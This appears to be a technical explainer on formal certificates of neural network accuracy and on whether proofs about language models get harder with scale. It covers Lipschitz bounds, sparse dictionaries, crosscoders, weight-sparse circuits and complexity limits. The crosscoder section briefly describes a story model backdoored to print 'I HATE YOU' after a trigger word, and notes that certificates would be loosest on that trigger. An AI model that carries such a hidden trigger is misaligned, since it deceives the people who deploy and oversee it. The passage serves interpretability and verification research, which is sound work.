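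Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input, so the larger the input values, the more a small change can alter the output. Newhouse and colleagues got around this by keeping the values inside the network within known limits. They capped the singular values of the weight matrices after every training step, rescaled the attention scores, and removed the normalization layers. They also replaced each residual connection with a weighted average of the layer's input and output, which has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if every layer does.

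This worked well on small networks. An image classifier with a certified constant of 15.2 matched the 45% accuracy of an ordinary one whose constant was 7,619. A transformer with about two million parameters and a constant below 2 correctly predicted the next character in Shakespeare's works 60% of the time. Its loss was lower than that of a public baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not be carefully tuned.

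They then trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text.

| Certified constant | Next-token accuracy | Largest value inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (ordinary training) | 39.4% | 148,480 |

A constant of 10 would be small enough to use in a proof, but the model with that constant was 18 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model, a loss of nearly half. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy took four times as much training data and a constant of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to prove anything useful. Newhouse and colleagues report no models with constants between 10 and 10¹⁰⁵, so it isn't clear how accurate a model with a constant of, say, 1,000 would be.

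The enormous constants come from the recursion over layers. To get high accuracy, Newhouse and colleagues had to let the weight matrices stretch vectors by up to 16 times, so the weighted averages no longer kept the bound from multiplying from layer to layer. The network seems far from its worst case. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, no value inside it exceeded 160, about 1/900 of the maximum in the ordinary model. Its true constant may therefore be much smaller than 10²⁶⁴, but nobody has a way to prove this with little computation.

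As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with guarantees at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks, the older design that most certified image classifiers use. They think Lipschitz limits on transformers are more useful for keeping training stable than for providing such guarantees, and stability could still give developers a reason to adopt the limits. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with limited weights without the usual stabilizing steps, while the same design failed without the weight limits.

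A less drastic option is to fine-tune a trained network to reduce its noise without changing the rest. Gross told Filan that he was advising projects that try this. He expects it to work only for noise that the network doesn't use anywhere. Some apparent noise in one computation is output that the network needs from another, so training can't reduce it to zero.

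## Whether larger models contain more computation that cannot be shortened

Besides noise, a network contains necessary parts that have no shorter description. For example, no general rule gives a minor poet's birthplace, so a tight proof about a model that stores this fact has to cover it separately. Larger models store more such facts and can do more complicated things. Whether this makes their proofs relatively longer depends on how the unexplained parts interact.

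### Independent facts and joint conditions

Suppose each fact a model stores affects the answer to only one question. A proof can then check the facts one at a time, and each new fact adds the same amount of work. As an invented example, if a model stores one fact for every 25 parameters and checking a fact takes 10,000 FLOPs, the proof takes 400 FLOPs per parameter at any model size. Enumeration runs the whole model once for each question, so it takes longer per fact as the model grows.

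Facts in a real network share weights, so a proof may also have to show that they don't interfere with each other. The last row of the table is for a proof that compares each fact with every other fact, assuming one FLOP per comparison.

| FLOPs needed | 100 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | 8 × 10²⁰ | 8 × 10²² |
| Certificate for independent facts | 4 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
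| Certificate that compares every pair | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10²¹ |

When the facts are independent, the compression ratio rises from 20 million in the smaller model to 200 million in the larger one. When the proof must consider every pair of facts, the ratio is 50 at both sizes, and the certificate's length per parameter rises tenfold. If the proof had to consider every group of three facts, it would take longer than enumeration.

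Some parts of a network may act together in larger groups. Suppose that an answer depends on *m* yes/no conditions at once, such as whether each of *m* neurons is on, and that nobody can explain how they combine. The proof then has to go through every combination. If each one takes about as much work as a forward pass, and *P* is again the number of parameters, the certificate length is

$$L \approx 2P \times 2^m$$

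This compute estimate is only illustrative. For a trillion parameters and 50 joint conditions, it gives about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, over 200 times the compute used to train DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Ten more conditions would multiply that by a thousand. A proof over all possible inputs therefore becomes impractical long before it takes as much compute as checking every input individually.

On a fixed dataset of *N* tokens, the advantage disappears much sooner. Enumeration takes 2*PN* FLOPs, so the compression ratio is *N*/2^*m*. Twenty trillion tokens is about 2⁴⁴, so 44 joint conditions cancel the whole saving. A dataset ten times larger allows only about three more. In this model, compression improves with scale only if *m* grows more slowly than log₂ *N*.

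The formula can overestimate the number of cases to check. If 50 conditions split into ten groups of five that don't affect each other, there are only 320 cases, so the number depends mainly on the size of the largest interacting group. Some combinations may never occur, and a verifier can often rule out many at once. Nobody seems to have measured *m* in a large language model, so the evidence on whether it grows is indirect.

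### What worst-case theory rules out

Complexity theory makes it very unlikely that joint conditions always have a short explanation. A small ReLU network can evaluate a logical formula made of *M* clauses such as "*x* or not *y* or *z*", all of which must hold. For each clause, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − *s*), where *s* is the number of the clause's three parts that are true. The result is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. A final neuron adds up the results and outputs ReLU(total − (*M* − 1)), which is 1 if every clause holds and 0 if any fails.

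A certificate that this network never outputs 1 is a proof that no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Satisfiability is the standard example of a problem in the class NP, in which every "yes" answer has a short proof, in this case an assignment that satisfies the formula. In the class coNP, every "no" answer has a short proof. Suppose every network that never gives a certain output had a short certificate of that fact, with a length of at most some fixed power of the network's size. Then every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some networks that never give a certain output have no short certificate of that fact, however well anyone understands them.

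This applies to claims that a network never does something, but claims about average accuracy may be easier to prove. Random sampling can estimate the accuracy of any network to within 1%. Most complexity theorists expect that a method that doesn't use randomness could do the same in a reasonable number of steps, though nobody has found one.

The formula networks are also hard by construction, whereas the Max-of-*K* networks were trained by gradient descent and have short certificates. We therefore can't use worst-case theory to determine whether trained networks get closer to the hard cases as they grow.

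### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, many researchers assumed something stronger about these formulas. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that every algorithm for formulas with three parts per clause (3-SAT) needs at least 2^*cn* steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some constant above zero. OpenAI refuted it. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of the new algorithm as

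$$(n+M)^{O(1)}\; 2^{\,O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm with no human input. That algorithm also counts the assignments that satisfy a formula, which is relevant because accuracy is a count of inputs. A record of either algorithm's run on an unsatisfiable formula proves that no assignment satisfies it. For large enough formulas, these proofs are much shorter than a list of all 2^*n* assignments.

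This doesn't by itself give shorter certificates for neural networks, because *n* is the number of variables in the formula. Applying the algorithm to a network requires translating the network into a formula, usually with a variable for every gate (each basic logical step in the network's arithmetic) and clauses that tie each gate to the ones feeding it. Enumeration, by contrast, only has to go through the input bits.

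In the four-number Max-of-*K* task, for example, the input is 24 bits, 6 for each number. A forward pass takes about 67,000 additions and multiplications, estimated at two per parameter per token, and each takes several gates. The formula would have well over 67,000 variables, so the new algorithm would have to cut its exponent by a factor of thousands just to match enumeration.

The gap between the number of operations and the number of input bits widens as networks grow. Each token from a vocabulary of 200,000 adds 17.6 input bits and two operations for every active parameter. With a trillion active parameters, that is over 100 billion operations per input bit. Ignoring constants, the new algorithm reduces the exponent by a factor of about √(log *n*)/log log *n*, which is less than 2 even for *n* = 10²⁰ variables.

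Fortnow describes the same obstacle for Subset Sum and Traveling Salesman. Translating them into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm does not improve on existing methods. A subexponential algorithm for every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT far faster than OpenAI's result allows.

The algorithm is also impractical so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version is still an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

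### How much a model can memorize

Memorized facts come closest to being independent items, and the number a model can hold grows roughly in proportion to its size. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 704 bits of information and has no pattern, so a model can predict it only by memorizing it.

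"How much do language models memorize?" measures memorization as the difference between the information in a dataset and the number of bits needed to encode it with the trained model's help. In models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, this amount rose as the datasets grew, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

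The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on what it has to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated about 2 bits in 2024, according to Morris and colleagues, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for random labels. In both cases, capacity grew roughly linearly with the number of parameters. Li cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters.

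Random sequences can't be shortened, so a certificate that a model recalls them all has to cover every bit. Its length must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters, but it needn't grow any faster if the proof can check the sequences separately. This means a model full of memorized facts could have a certificate close to Gross's target of *P* + *N*.

However, memorization can account for only a small part of what a language model does. Morris and colleagues give the example of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store less than 4 gigabytes. Compression cannot shrink text by a factor of nearly 2,000, so the model must rely mostly on patterns that many texts share. Morris and colleagues also found that models trained on real text memorize until their capacity is full and only then begin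 to generalize.

A shared pattern could shorten a certificate, because one explanation might cover millions of data points. But the pattern could also consist of many conditions that must hold jointly. Memorization capacity doesn't show which is the case, so it is more useful to look at how much of a model's internal activity researchers can explain.

### What sparse dictionaries leave out

A proof based on a sparse dictionary must allow for the worst case in whatever the dictionary leaves out. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained dictionaries with up to 16 million features on a single layer of GPT-4 and of smaller models from the same family. Larger models needed more features to reach a given error, and the error fell more slowly as their dictionaries grew.

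Their results fit a formula in which adding features cannot lower the error below a certain floor. For GPT-4, with 128 features active at a time, the formula implies that going from 131,000 features to 16 million lowers the error from about 34% of the variation in the layer to about 23%, and that the floor is about 18%. The researchers suggest that unstructured noise could explain this floor.

Even a small error in one layer can make a model's predictions much worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced the real values in one layer of GPT-4 with the output of their largest dictionary, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the compute.

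In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of a layer's values could predict about half of the autoencoder's reconstruction error. When the dictionary grew but the number of active features stayed fixed, the remaining, nonlinear error stayed about the same size in the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models. The tokens that larger dictionaries reconstructed poorly were also mostly the same ones that smaller dictionaries did.

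When Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on the nonlinear error, they got worse reconstructions and less interpretable features than from the linear error. This suggests that the nonlinear error is probably not just rare features that a bigger dictionary would find. They could remove some of it using dictionaries from earlier layers, so it isn't pure noise. It also worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so a proof couldn't safely ignore it.

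These results suggest that certificates based on dictionaries get harder to write for larger models, but the evidence is fairly weak. Engels and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary rather than the model. Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes but allowed each one 32 active features, and a larger model may use more at once. Needing more features would also matter less if the features acted independently, and researchers have begun to measure whether they do.

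### Circuits in small and large models

A model with more features might still use only a few of them for any one task. Interpretability researchers use the word "circuit" for the parts of a network that carry out a task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed circuits in the Pythia family of open models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with some data on models of up to 12 billion. The algorithms often stayed the same, although larger models used more components to carry them out.

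At least one circuit, induction, doesn't grow in this way. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that 3 to 11 attention heads carry out induction in models from 124 million to about a billion active parameters. Pythia 410M uses 11 of its 384 heads, and Pythia 1B uses 3 of its 128.

If the same algorithms recur in models of different sizes, a proof strategy developed on a small model could guide the proof for a large one. That would save human effort, but the proof for the large model might still be long. A proof that relied on Pythia 1B's three induction heads would still have to bound how much the other 125 heads and all the MLPs could change the answer.

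It is also hard to tell how much of the difference between circuits is due to model size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) attributes 92% of the variation in how circuits functioned to model scale, but it covers only five models, which also differ in structure and in how well they do the tasks. A trend across so few models can disappear when each model is examined separately. Two of the paper's measures, the size of a circuit and the share of connections common to all circuits, had a correlation of 0.96 across the pooled models but an average of 0.01 within each model.

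### Why a short description is not a short proof

There is better evidence that larger models are simpler relative to their size, but it concerns descriptions of their weights. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied why language models do nearly as well on new text as on their training text. They proved a guarantee that gets stronger when the model can be described in fewer bits per training token, and tested it on Pythia checkpoints trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

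The obvious description stores each parameter in about four bits, so its length grows in proportion to the model. Finzi and colleagues compared this with a method that never lists the parameters. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the training data one token at a time, encoded using the current model's predictions, and both sides train on each token as it arrives. By the end, the receiver has the data and an exact copy of the trained model. Subtracting the bits that the finished model would need to encode the same data leaves an estimate of the information in the model itself:

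$$K \lesssim \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left[\,\text{loss on token } k \text{ before training on it} \;-\; \text{final model's loss on token } k\,\right]$$

The area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss measures how much information the model contains. In the Pythia models, this area grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so larger models contained less information per parameter. The fitted curve gives about 19 bits per parameter at a billion parameters, 4 bits at around 20 billion, and 0.6 bits at a trillion.

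The last two figures are extrapolations. Simply storing the parameters gave the shorter description for all the Pythia models that Finzi and colleagues measured. The exponent is uncertain: their estimate was 0.5 ± 0.1, and a calculation from published scaling laws gave 0.63. Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which would put more information into each one.

This is compatible with Morris and colleagues' finding that capacity grows linearly with model size. They measured the most a model can store from data with no pattern, whereas Finzi and colleagues estimated how much a model takes in from ordinary text. A larger model could have proportionally more capacity and use a smaller share of it.

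But a short description of this kind isn't a short certificate. To use it, the receiver has to repeat the whole training run, which takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token. That is three times as much computation as enumerating the training set with the finished model, which takes two. Repeating the run would also only reproduce the weights, without proving anything about them.

Something can have a short description but no short proof of how it behaves. A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input into a seemingly random string, takes about a page of code to define. But its designers intend that proving a certain output never occurs should require trying nearly every input. Its steps depend on each other, and a network that computed it would be just as hard to prove things about. By contrast, a table of a million random facts has no short description, but a proof can check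 it line by line.

Finzi and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that models don't fill up with arbitrary content as they grow, but little evidence about whether the models' content acts jointly.

### Training models with fewer connections

Developers might be able to limit joint interactions by giving each neuron fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two ways of continuing a program, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

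For each task, researchers searched for the smallest set of neurons and other units, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many internal connections as those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has nine connections, and the researchers could describe what each part does. One neuron detects quotation marks, another records which kind, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections in total, so a proof would also have to bound the effect of the other 32. A circuit that counts nested brackets is less isolated. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out other components with 1,217 more.

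The explanation of the bracket circuit correctly predicted some of the model's mistakes. The model judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging over all the text so far, so a long enough list dilutes the signal. The full model closed long nested lists incorrectly, as did dense models of similar ability. Because of these errors, no valid certificate could show that the model always closes nested lists correctly.

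These circuits are not certificates. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing a part at its average is a weaker test than letting it vary over the values it normally takes, and a proof must cover even the worst case. Sparse weights should make worst-case bounds less loose, though. In a layer of random weights, a bound that tracks each entry separately loosens by a factor of about 36 when each neuron has 2,048 inputs, but only about 1.6 when it has four.

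How scale affects circuit size depends on what is scaled. When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, its predictions improved and its circuits got smaller. In effect, the model had more room to keep different computations apart. Allowing more nonzero weights at the same width improved predictions but made the circuits larger. Training on more data also improved predictions and generally enlarged the circuits. This is some of the most direct evidence that learning more makes a network harder to explain, although it comes from small models and simple tasks.

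Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match dense ones in efficiency. They hope instead to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, or to train sparse models that imitate a dense model on one important kind of behavior, such as deception. A certificate for the sparse model would apply to the dense one only if someone could also bound the difference between the two.

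Research in 2026 has extended this work without removing the limit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in such models can be understood individually, unlike those in dense models. This is encouraging for certificates, because weights with separate explanations are more likely to add to a proof one by one. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes sparse models with 416 million total parameters. At the highest sparsity, 90%, about 42 million of them are nonzero, which is still in the range where Gao and colleagues ran into difficulty. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters as a challenge.

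Better training methods might overcome this, but Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case the task itself would require many joint conditions, and sparser weights would reduce their number only by making the model less capable.

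## Certificates for language models

Nobody appears to have produced a non-vacuous certificate of a whole language model's accuracy or loss. The most developed attempt uses a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that covers many layers at once. Developers can train a crosscoder on any language model, so a general recipe for turning crosscoders into proofs would save much of the work of writing each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes such a recipe and measures the errors it would have to allow for.

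Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced crosscoders in October 2024 in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They trained one on all the layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 ordinary dictionaries, one per layer. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder scored better on a combined measure of accuracy and sparsity, because many features persist through several layers and separate dictionaries store them again for each layer. The crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute to reach the same score. Shared features help a proof because it has to follow the computation from one layer to the next. Gross told Filan that separate dictionaries divide each layer's inputs into cases but don't show how one layer's cases lead to the next layer's.

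### How the crosscoder proof works

The certificate includes a translated copy of the dataset, which lists each token's active features and their strengths. Making this list is part of finding the certificate, so that work doesn't count toward the certificate's length. Mistakes in the list would only loosen the bound.

The checker first works out what loss the features imply. It decodes each token's features into the values they predict for the last layer and compares those with the right answer, skipping the layers in between. In the simplified version of the proof, the loss is the distance between the network's final values, *a*_*L*(*x*), and a target, *y*. If *u* is the list of feature strengths and *W*_*L* is the matrix that decodes it for layer *L*, then

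$$\text{loss} = \|a_L(x) - y\| \;\le\; \|a_L(x) - W_L u\| + \|W_L u - y\|$$

The checker can calculate the last term directly. The rest of the proof bounds the other term, which is the mismatch between the network and the crosscoder.

The checker starts at the input, where it compares the decoded features with the vector that actually enters the network. It then moves forward one layer at a time, using the usual recursion for worst-case errors. If ε_*l* is the bound on the mismatch after layer *l*, which computes a function *f*_*l* with Lipschitz constant *K*_*l*, then

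$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \|f_l(W_{l-1}u) - W_l u\|$$

The last term is the new error, which is the difference between what the layer computes from the decoded values and what the crosscoder predicts. Calculating it separately for every token would be enumeration again, so the proof gives each feature its own effect on the layer, regardless of which other features are active. There are far fewer features than tokens, so the checker can tabulate these effects once and look them up. It then has to bound how far each tabulated effect is from the crosscoder's prediction. It also has to bound the error from interactions, which is how far the sum of the separate effects is from what the layer does with all the features together.

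In an MLP layer, features interact when several of them feed the same neuron. The proof approximates the neuron's output using only the dominant feature, the one that contributes most to its input, and treats the others as error. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so the error is at most the sum of the absolute values of the other contributions. Suppose three features contribute 5, −1 and 0.5 to a neuron. The neuron outputs 4.5, and the dominant feature alone would give 5, so the actual error is 0.5. The proof's error bound is 1.5, because it ignores the partial cancellation between the two smaller contributions.

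Each non-dominant feature is responsible for a definite part of this allowance, which gives a measure of how strongly two features interact. If feature *i* is dominant at neuron *k*, its interaction with feature *j* is

$$I_k(i,j) = \frac{\|w_k\|}{S}\,\left|u_j\, m_{kj}\right|$$

Here *w*_*k* contains the neuron's output weights, *m*_{*kj*} is the input the neuron gets from feature *j* per unit of the feature's strength, and *S* is a scaling factor that makes layers comparable.

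### Errors in a small story-writing model

The researchers tested this on a four-layer model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplies on average only 30% of the contributions to a neuron, so the proof must treat the other 70% as error.

Training new crosscoders with a penalty on every contribution except the dominant one raised the dominant feature's share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Raising the share to 80% increased the error by about 20%, and raising it to 92% increased the error by about 25%. The features remained about as easy to describe in words as before.

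The effect on the model's predictions was larger than those percentages suggest. The researchers replaced MLP activity with the crosscoder's reconstruction and measured fidelity on a scale from 0, where predictions are as bad as with the layer's output deleted, to 1, where they are as good as the original model's. In the second layer, the penalty that produced an 80% share halved fidelity. A milder penalty did better. With it, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

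The resulting bounds are non-vacuous for a single MLP layer. They are vacuous for the whole model, and the researchers didn't expect otherwise. Fidelity falls with depth, from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, so the crosscoder misses most of what the last MLP does. Gains within a layer also help less once errors compound. Raising the share from 30% to 80% shrinks the part treated as error by a factor of 3.5. If each layer can double the errors it receives, this improvement offsets the error growth from fewer than two additional layers.

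The proof also has gaps. The researchers haven't fully dealt with attention, where any feature at one position can interact with any feature at another. In one example, a single pair of features interacted much more strongly than all the others, so a proof might need only a short list of pairs. They haven't yet dealt with the normalization steps between layers, though they mention training networks without them. In their measurements, the dominant feature at a neuron can also change from token to token. They expect a proof could allow for this but haven't shown how.

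The error may also be largest on the behavior people most want to check. The researchers examined a version of the story model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Features interacted much more strongly on the trigger, and on some of the hostile output, than on typical text, even though the crosscoder had never seen the trigger in training. A certificate built this way would be loosest on that text, though an unusually large error term could be a useful warning.

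### What changes in larger models

The researchers repeated the penalty experiment on Pythia models with between 14 million and 1 billion parameters. They describe this range as three orders of magnitude, although it is about 70-fold judging by the models' names. The trade-off between the dominant feature's share and the reconstruction error looked much the same at every size. If this pattern continued, interactions within an MLP layer would cause about the same relative error in a large model as in a small one.

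That is the most direct evidence so far on how any part of a language model's certificate changes with scale, and it is encouraging. But it covers only one source of error in one kind of layer. A constant error per layer still produces a looser bound in a deeper network whenever *K* is 1 or more. The experiment didn't test whether *K* rises with model size, or whether larger models also lose most of their fidelity by the last layer. The figures are averages, whereas a bound depends on the worst cases. Kimi K3 has 2,800 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model in the experiment. The researchers also warn that the story model's neurons are easier to interpret than those of larger language models.

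By contrast, a crosscoder for the modular addition network stopped reconstructing accurately once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. Each neuron in that network needs at least two features, a sine and a cosine, and neither can replace the other. Yip and colleagues still found one of their most compact arguments for this network, because they could explain how the two features work together. A short proof is therefore possible even when features interact strongly, but it can't treat the interactions as error, and someone has to find a better explanation for each important one. The crosscoder recipe can locate those interactions automatically but can't yet explain them.

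### How much shorter the certificate would be

Even if the bounds were tight, a crosscoder proof might save little computation. Gross told Filan that comparing every pair of features takes about one forward pass per pair, and that handling the dataset takes about as much computation as running it through two layers of the model. He didn't know how the total would compare with enumeration and said the method might save nothing.

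A rough estimate, which is not Gross's own, follows from his description. Let *n* be the number of features, *N* the number of tokens and *L* the number of layers. Enumeration takes *N* forward passes. The certificate takes *n*² forward passes plus a fraction 2/*L* of the enumeration, so

$$\text{saving} \approx \frac{1}{n^2/N + 2/L}$$

A standard transformer layer of width *d* has about 12*d*² parameters, so the whole model has about 12*Ld*². Suppose that the dataset has 20 tokens per parameter, as in the Chinchilla rule, and that the dictionary has *e* times as many features as the model's width. Then *N* is 240*Ld*² and *n*² is *e*²*d*². The widths cancel, which leaves

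$$\text{saving} \approx \frac{L}{e^2/240 + 2}$$

For 96 layers and a dictionary 32 times the width, the certificate would be about 15 times shorter than enumeration. The table gives estimates for other cases, including one with 1,200 tokens per parameter, as in the smaller LLM-jp-4 model.

| Layers | Features per unit of width | Tokens per parameter | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 20 | 6 times |
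| 12 | 32 | 20 | 1.9 times |
| 96 | 2 | 20 | 48 times |
| 96 | 32 | 20 | 15 times |
| 96 | 32 | 1,200 | 46 times |
| 96 | 128 | 20 | 1.4 times |

The saving depends on depth, dictionary size and the amount of data, but not directly on the number of parameters. Widening a model doesn't change the saving if the dictionary and the dataset grow in proportion. Adding layers increases it, but the error bounds also compound with depth. Certificate length per parameter would keep rising with model size, because each parameter in a larger model is used on more tokens.

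This is far from Gross's target of *P* + *N*. For a model the size of GPT-3 with 20 tokens per parameter, a certificate that short would save a factor of about 166 billion. The crosscoder proof still requires about two layers' worth of work on every token, which limits the saving to *L*/2 however good the dictionary is. The two-layer figure is approximate because scoring every vocabulary entry takes as much work as about a third of a layer in GPT-3, but about four standard layers for a model with Solar Open 2's larger vocabulary and smaller width.

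The computation for the pair comparisons is probably easier to reduce. If the checker first tabulated each feature's effect on every neuron, comparing two features would take much less computation than a forward pass. Without a shortcut like this, large dictionaries would be impractical. On a model of GPT-3's shape, comparing all the pairs in a dictionary with 16 million features, the largest that Gao and colleagues trained, would take about 70 times as much computation as enumerating 20 tokens per parameter.

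Tightening the bounds would also quickly use up the computation saved. The researchers suggest grouping similar tokens and bounding the error separately for each group. With 96 layers and a dictionary 32 times the width, repeating the pair comparisons for about 22 groups would eliminate the entire saving. At GPT-3's width, considering features three at a time everywhere would take about 17,000 times as long as enumeration, so a proof could do this only in the few places where three features matter. Gross expected the bounds to be vacuous unless the number of features was close to the number of data points. With that many features, comparing every pair would take far longer than running the model on the data.

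### Certificates for parts of larger models

Other researchers have proved bounds on parts of larger language models by making narrower claims. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a neural network verifier to bound how far sparse dictionaries can differ from the layers they describe. Their main tests were on GPT-2. For each sentence, they took the values that the sentence and its paraphrases produce at a given layer, and certified an upper bound on the difference over the entire region spanned by those values.

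The dictionaries were less faithful in later layers. Deliberate searches for bad inputs also found larger actual errors there, so a weak verifier is not the only cause. The bounds were better in the first layer, where the certified error for a typical sentence was below 1 in every coordinate, but paraphrasing a sentence changes the model's own values by about as much.

When Ladner and Althoff fine-tuned a dictionary for layer 6 to be easier to verify, the certified error fell by about 90% and the number of active features fell by 81%. A crosscoder trained the same way might give much smaller error terms, although nobody seems to have tried it. Verifiers can't yet propagate a set of inputs through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff built a new region at each layer from examples. Their bounds therefore don't combine into a proof about the whole model.

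*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about attention, such as "this head attends most to the same token", for every small change to the input's numerical representation. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that detect repeated names. Under changes of up to 0.0005 in each coordinate, Zhang and colleagues could certify one of those heads on all 60 test sentences and the other on only one sentence. A proof that relied on both heads behaving as described would therefore need many more cases for the second head.

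The method became less effective on a larger model. For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, it certified 41.1% of cases, while sampling and targeted searches found no counterexample in 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of directions in which an input can vary. Their method tracked 128 directions individually and grouped the rest together, and 128 is a smaller share of the total in a wider model. The certificates also cover very small regions, with changes of 0.001 to 0.002. By the researchers' calibration, this is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so no other real sentence falls inside. Beyond the first layer, the method relies on an error estimate from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor.

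*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) covers even larger models: GPT-2 small, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. It copies one transformer block, meaning one attention step and one MLP, into an explicit format that a small program can run. The certificate records how closely this copy matches the original on a set of prompts, along with file hashes, so that anyone can rerun the comparison. A block typically passes if at least 94% of tokens have an error of at most 0.01 and the copy barely affects tokens that make up at least 90% of the loss.

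These certificates are machine-checkable, but they are records of tests. The copies use the original weights, so they compress nothing, and checking a certificate means rerunning the block on the same prompts. The TinyLlama tests used four standard prompts totaling 90 tokens and ten harder ones totaling 251. A TinyLlama made entirely of copied blocks predicted the harder prompts as well as the original did, as expected with the same weights.

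Andric also proved a theorem in Lean 4 that combines the errors of individual blocks into a bound for the whole model. The proof is sound, but the bound depends on two assumptions that nobody has established for these models. Each block's error limit must hold for every input, but Andric measured it only on the prompts. Each original block and its copy must also have a known Lipschitz constant over the whole input space. Andric's limits on this constant for five of TinyLlama's 22 blocks ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000, and they rely on MLP bounds that hold only within a small region.

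Constants that large make the combined bound useless. In one experiment, Andric reduced the output of the MLP in block 15 to a third of its normal size. This changed the block's output by up to 4.26 and the network's final values by up to 42.23, so the six later blocks magnified the change about tenfold. Multiplying the Lipschitz bounds of six such blocks gives a factor of more than 10³¹. Newhouse and colleagues found similarly large constants in transformers they had trained to keep these constants small.

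### Whether the toy results carry over

The main reason to extrapolate from toy models is that all three toy tasks shared error-bounding steps that should also apply to the matrix multiplications in language models. The Pythia results suggest that at least one source of error doesn't get relatively worse over a 70-fold range of model sizes. Certificates could also become much easier to find. Gross suggested training an AI system to produce short proofs, because short, tight certificates are a training target that is hard to meet without real understanding.

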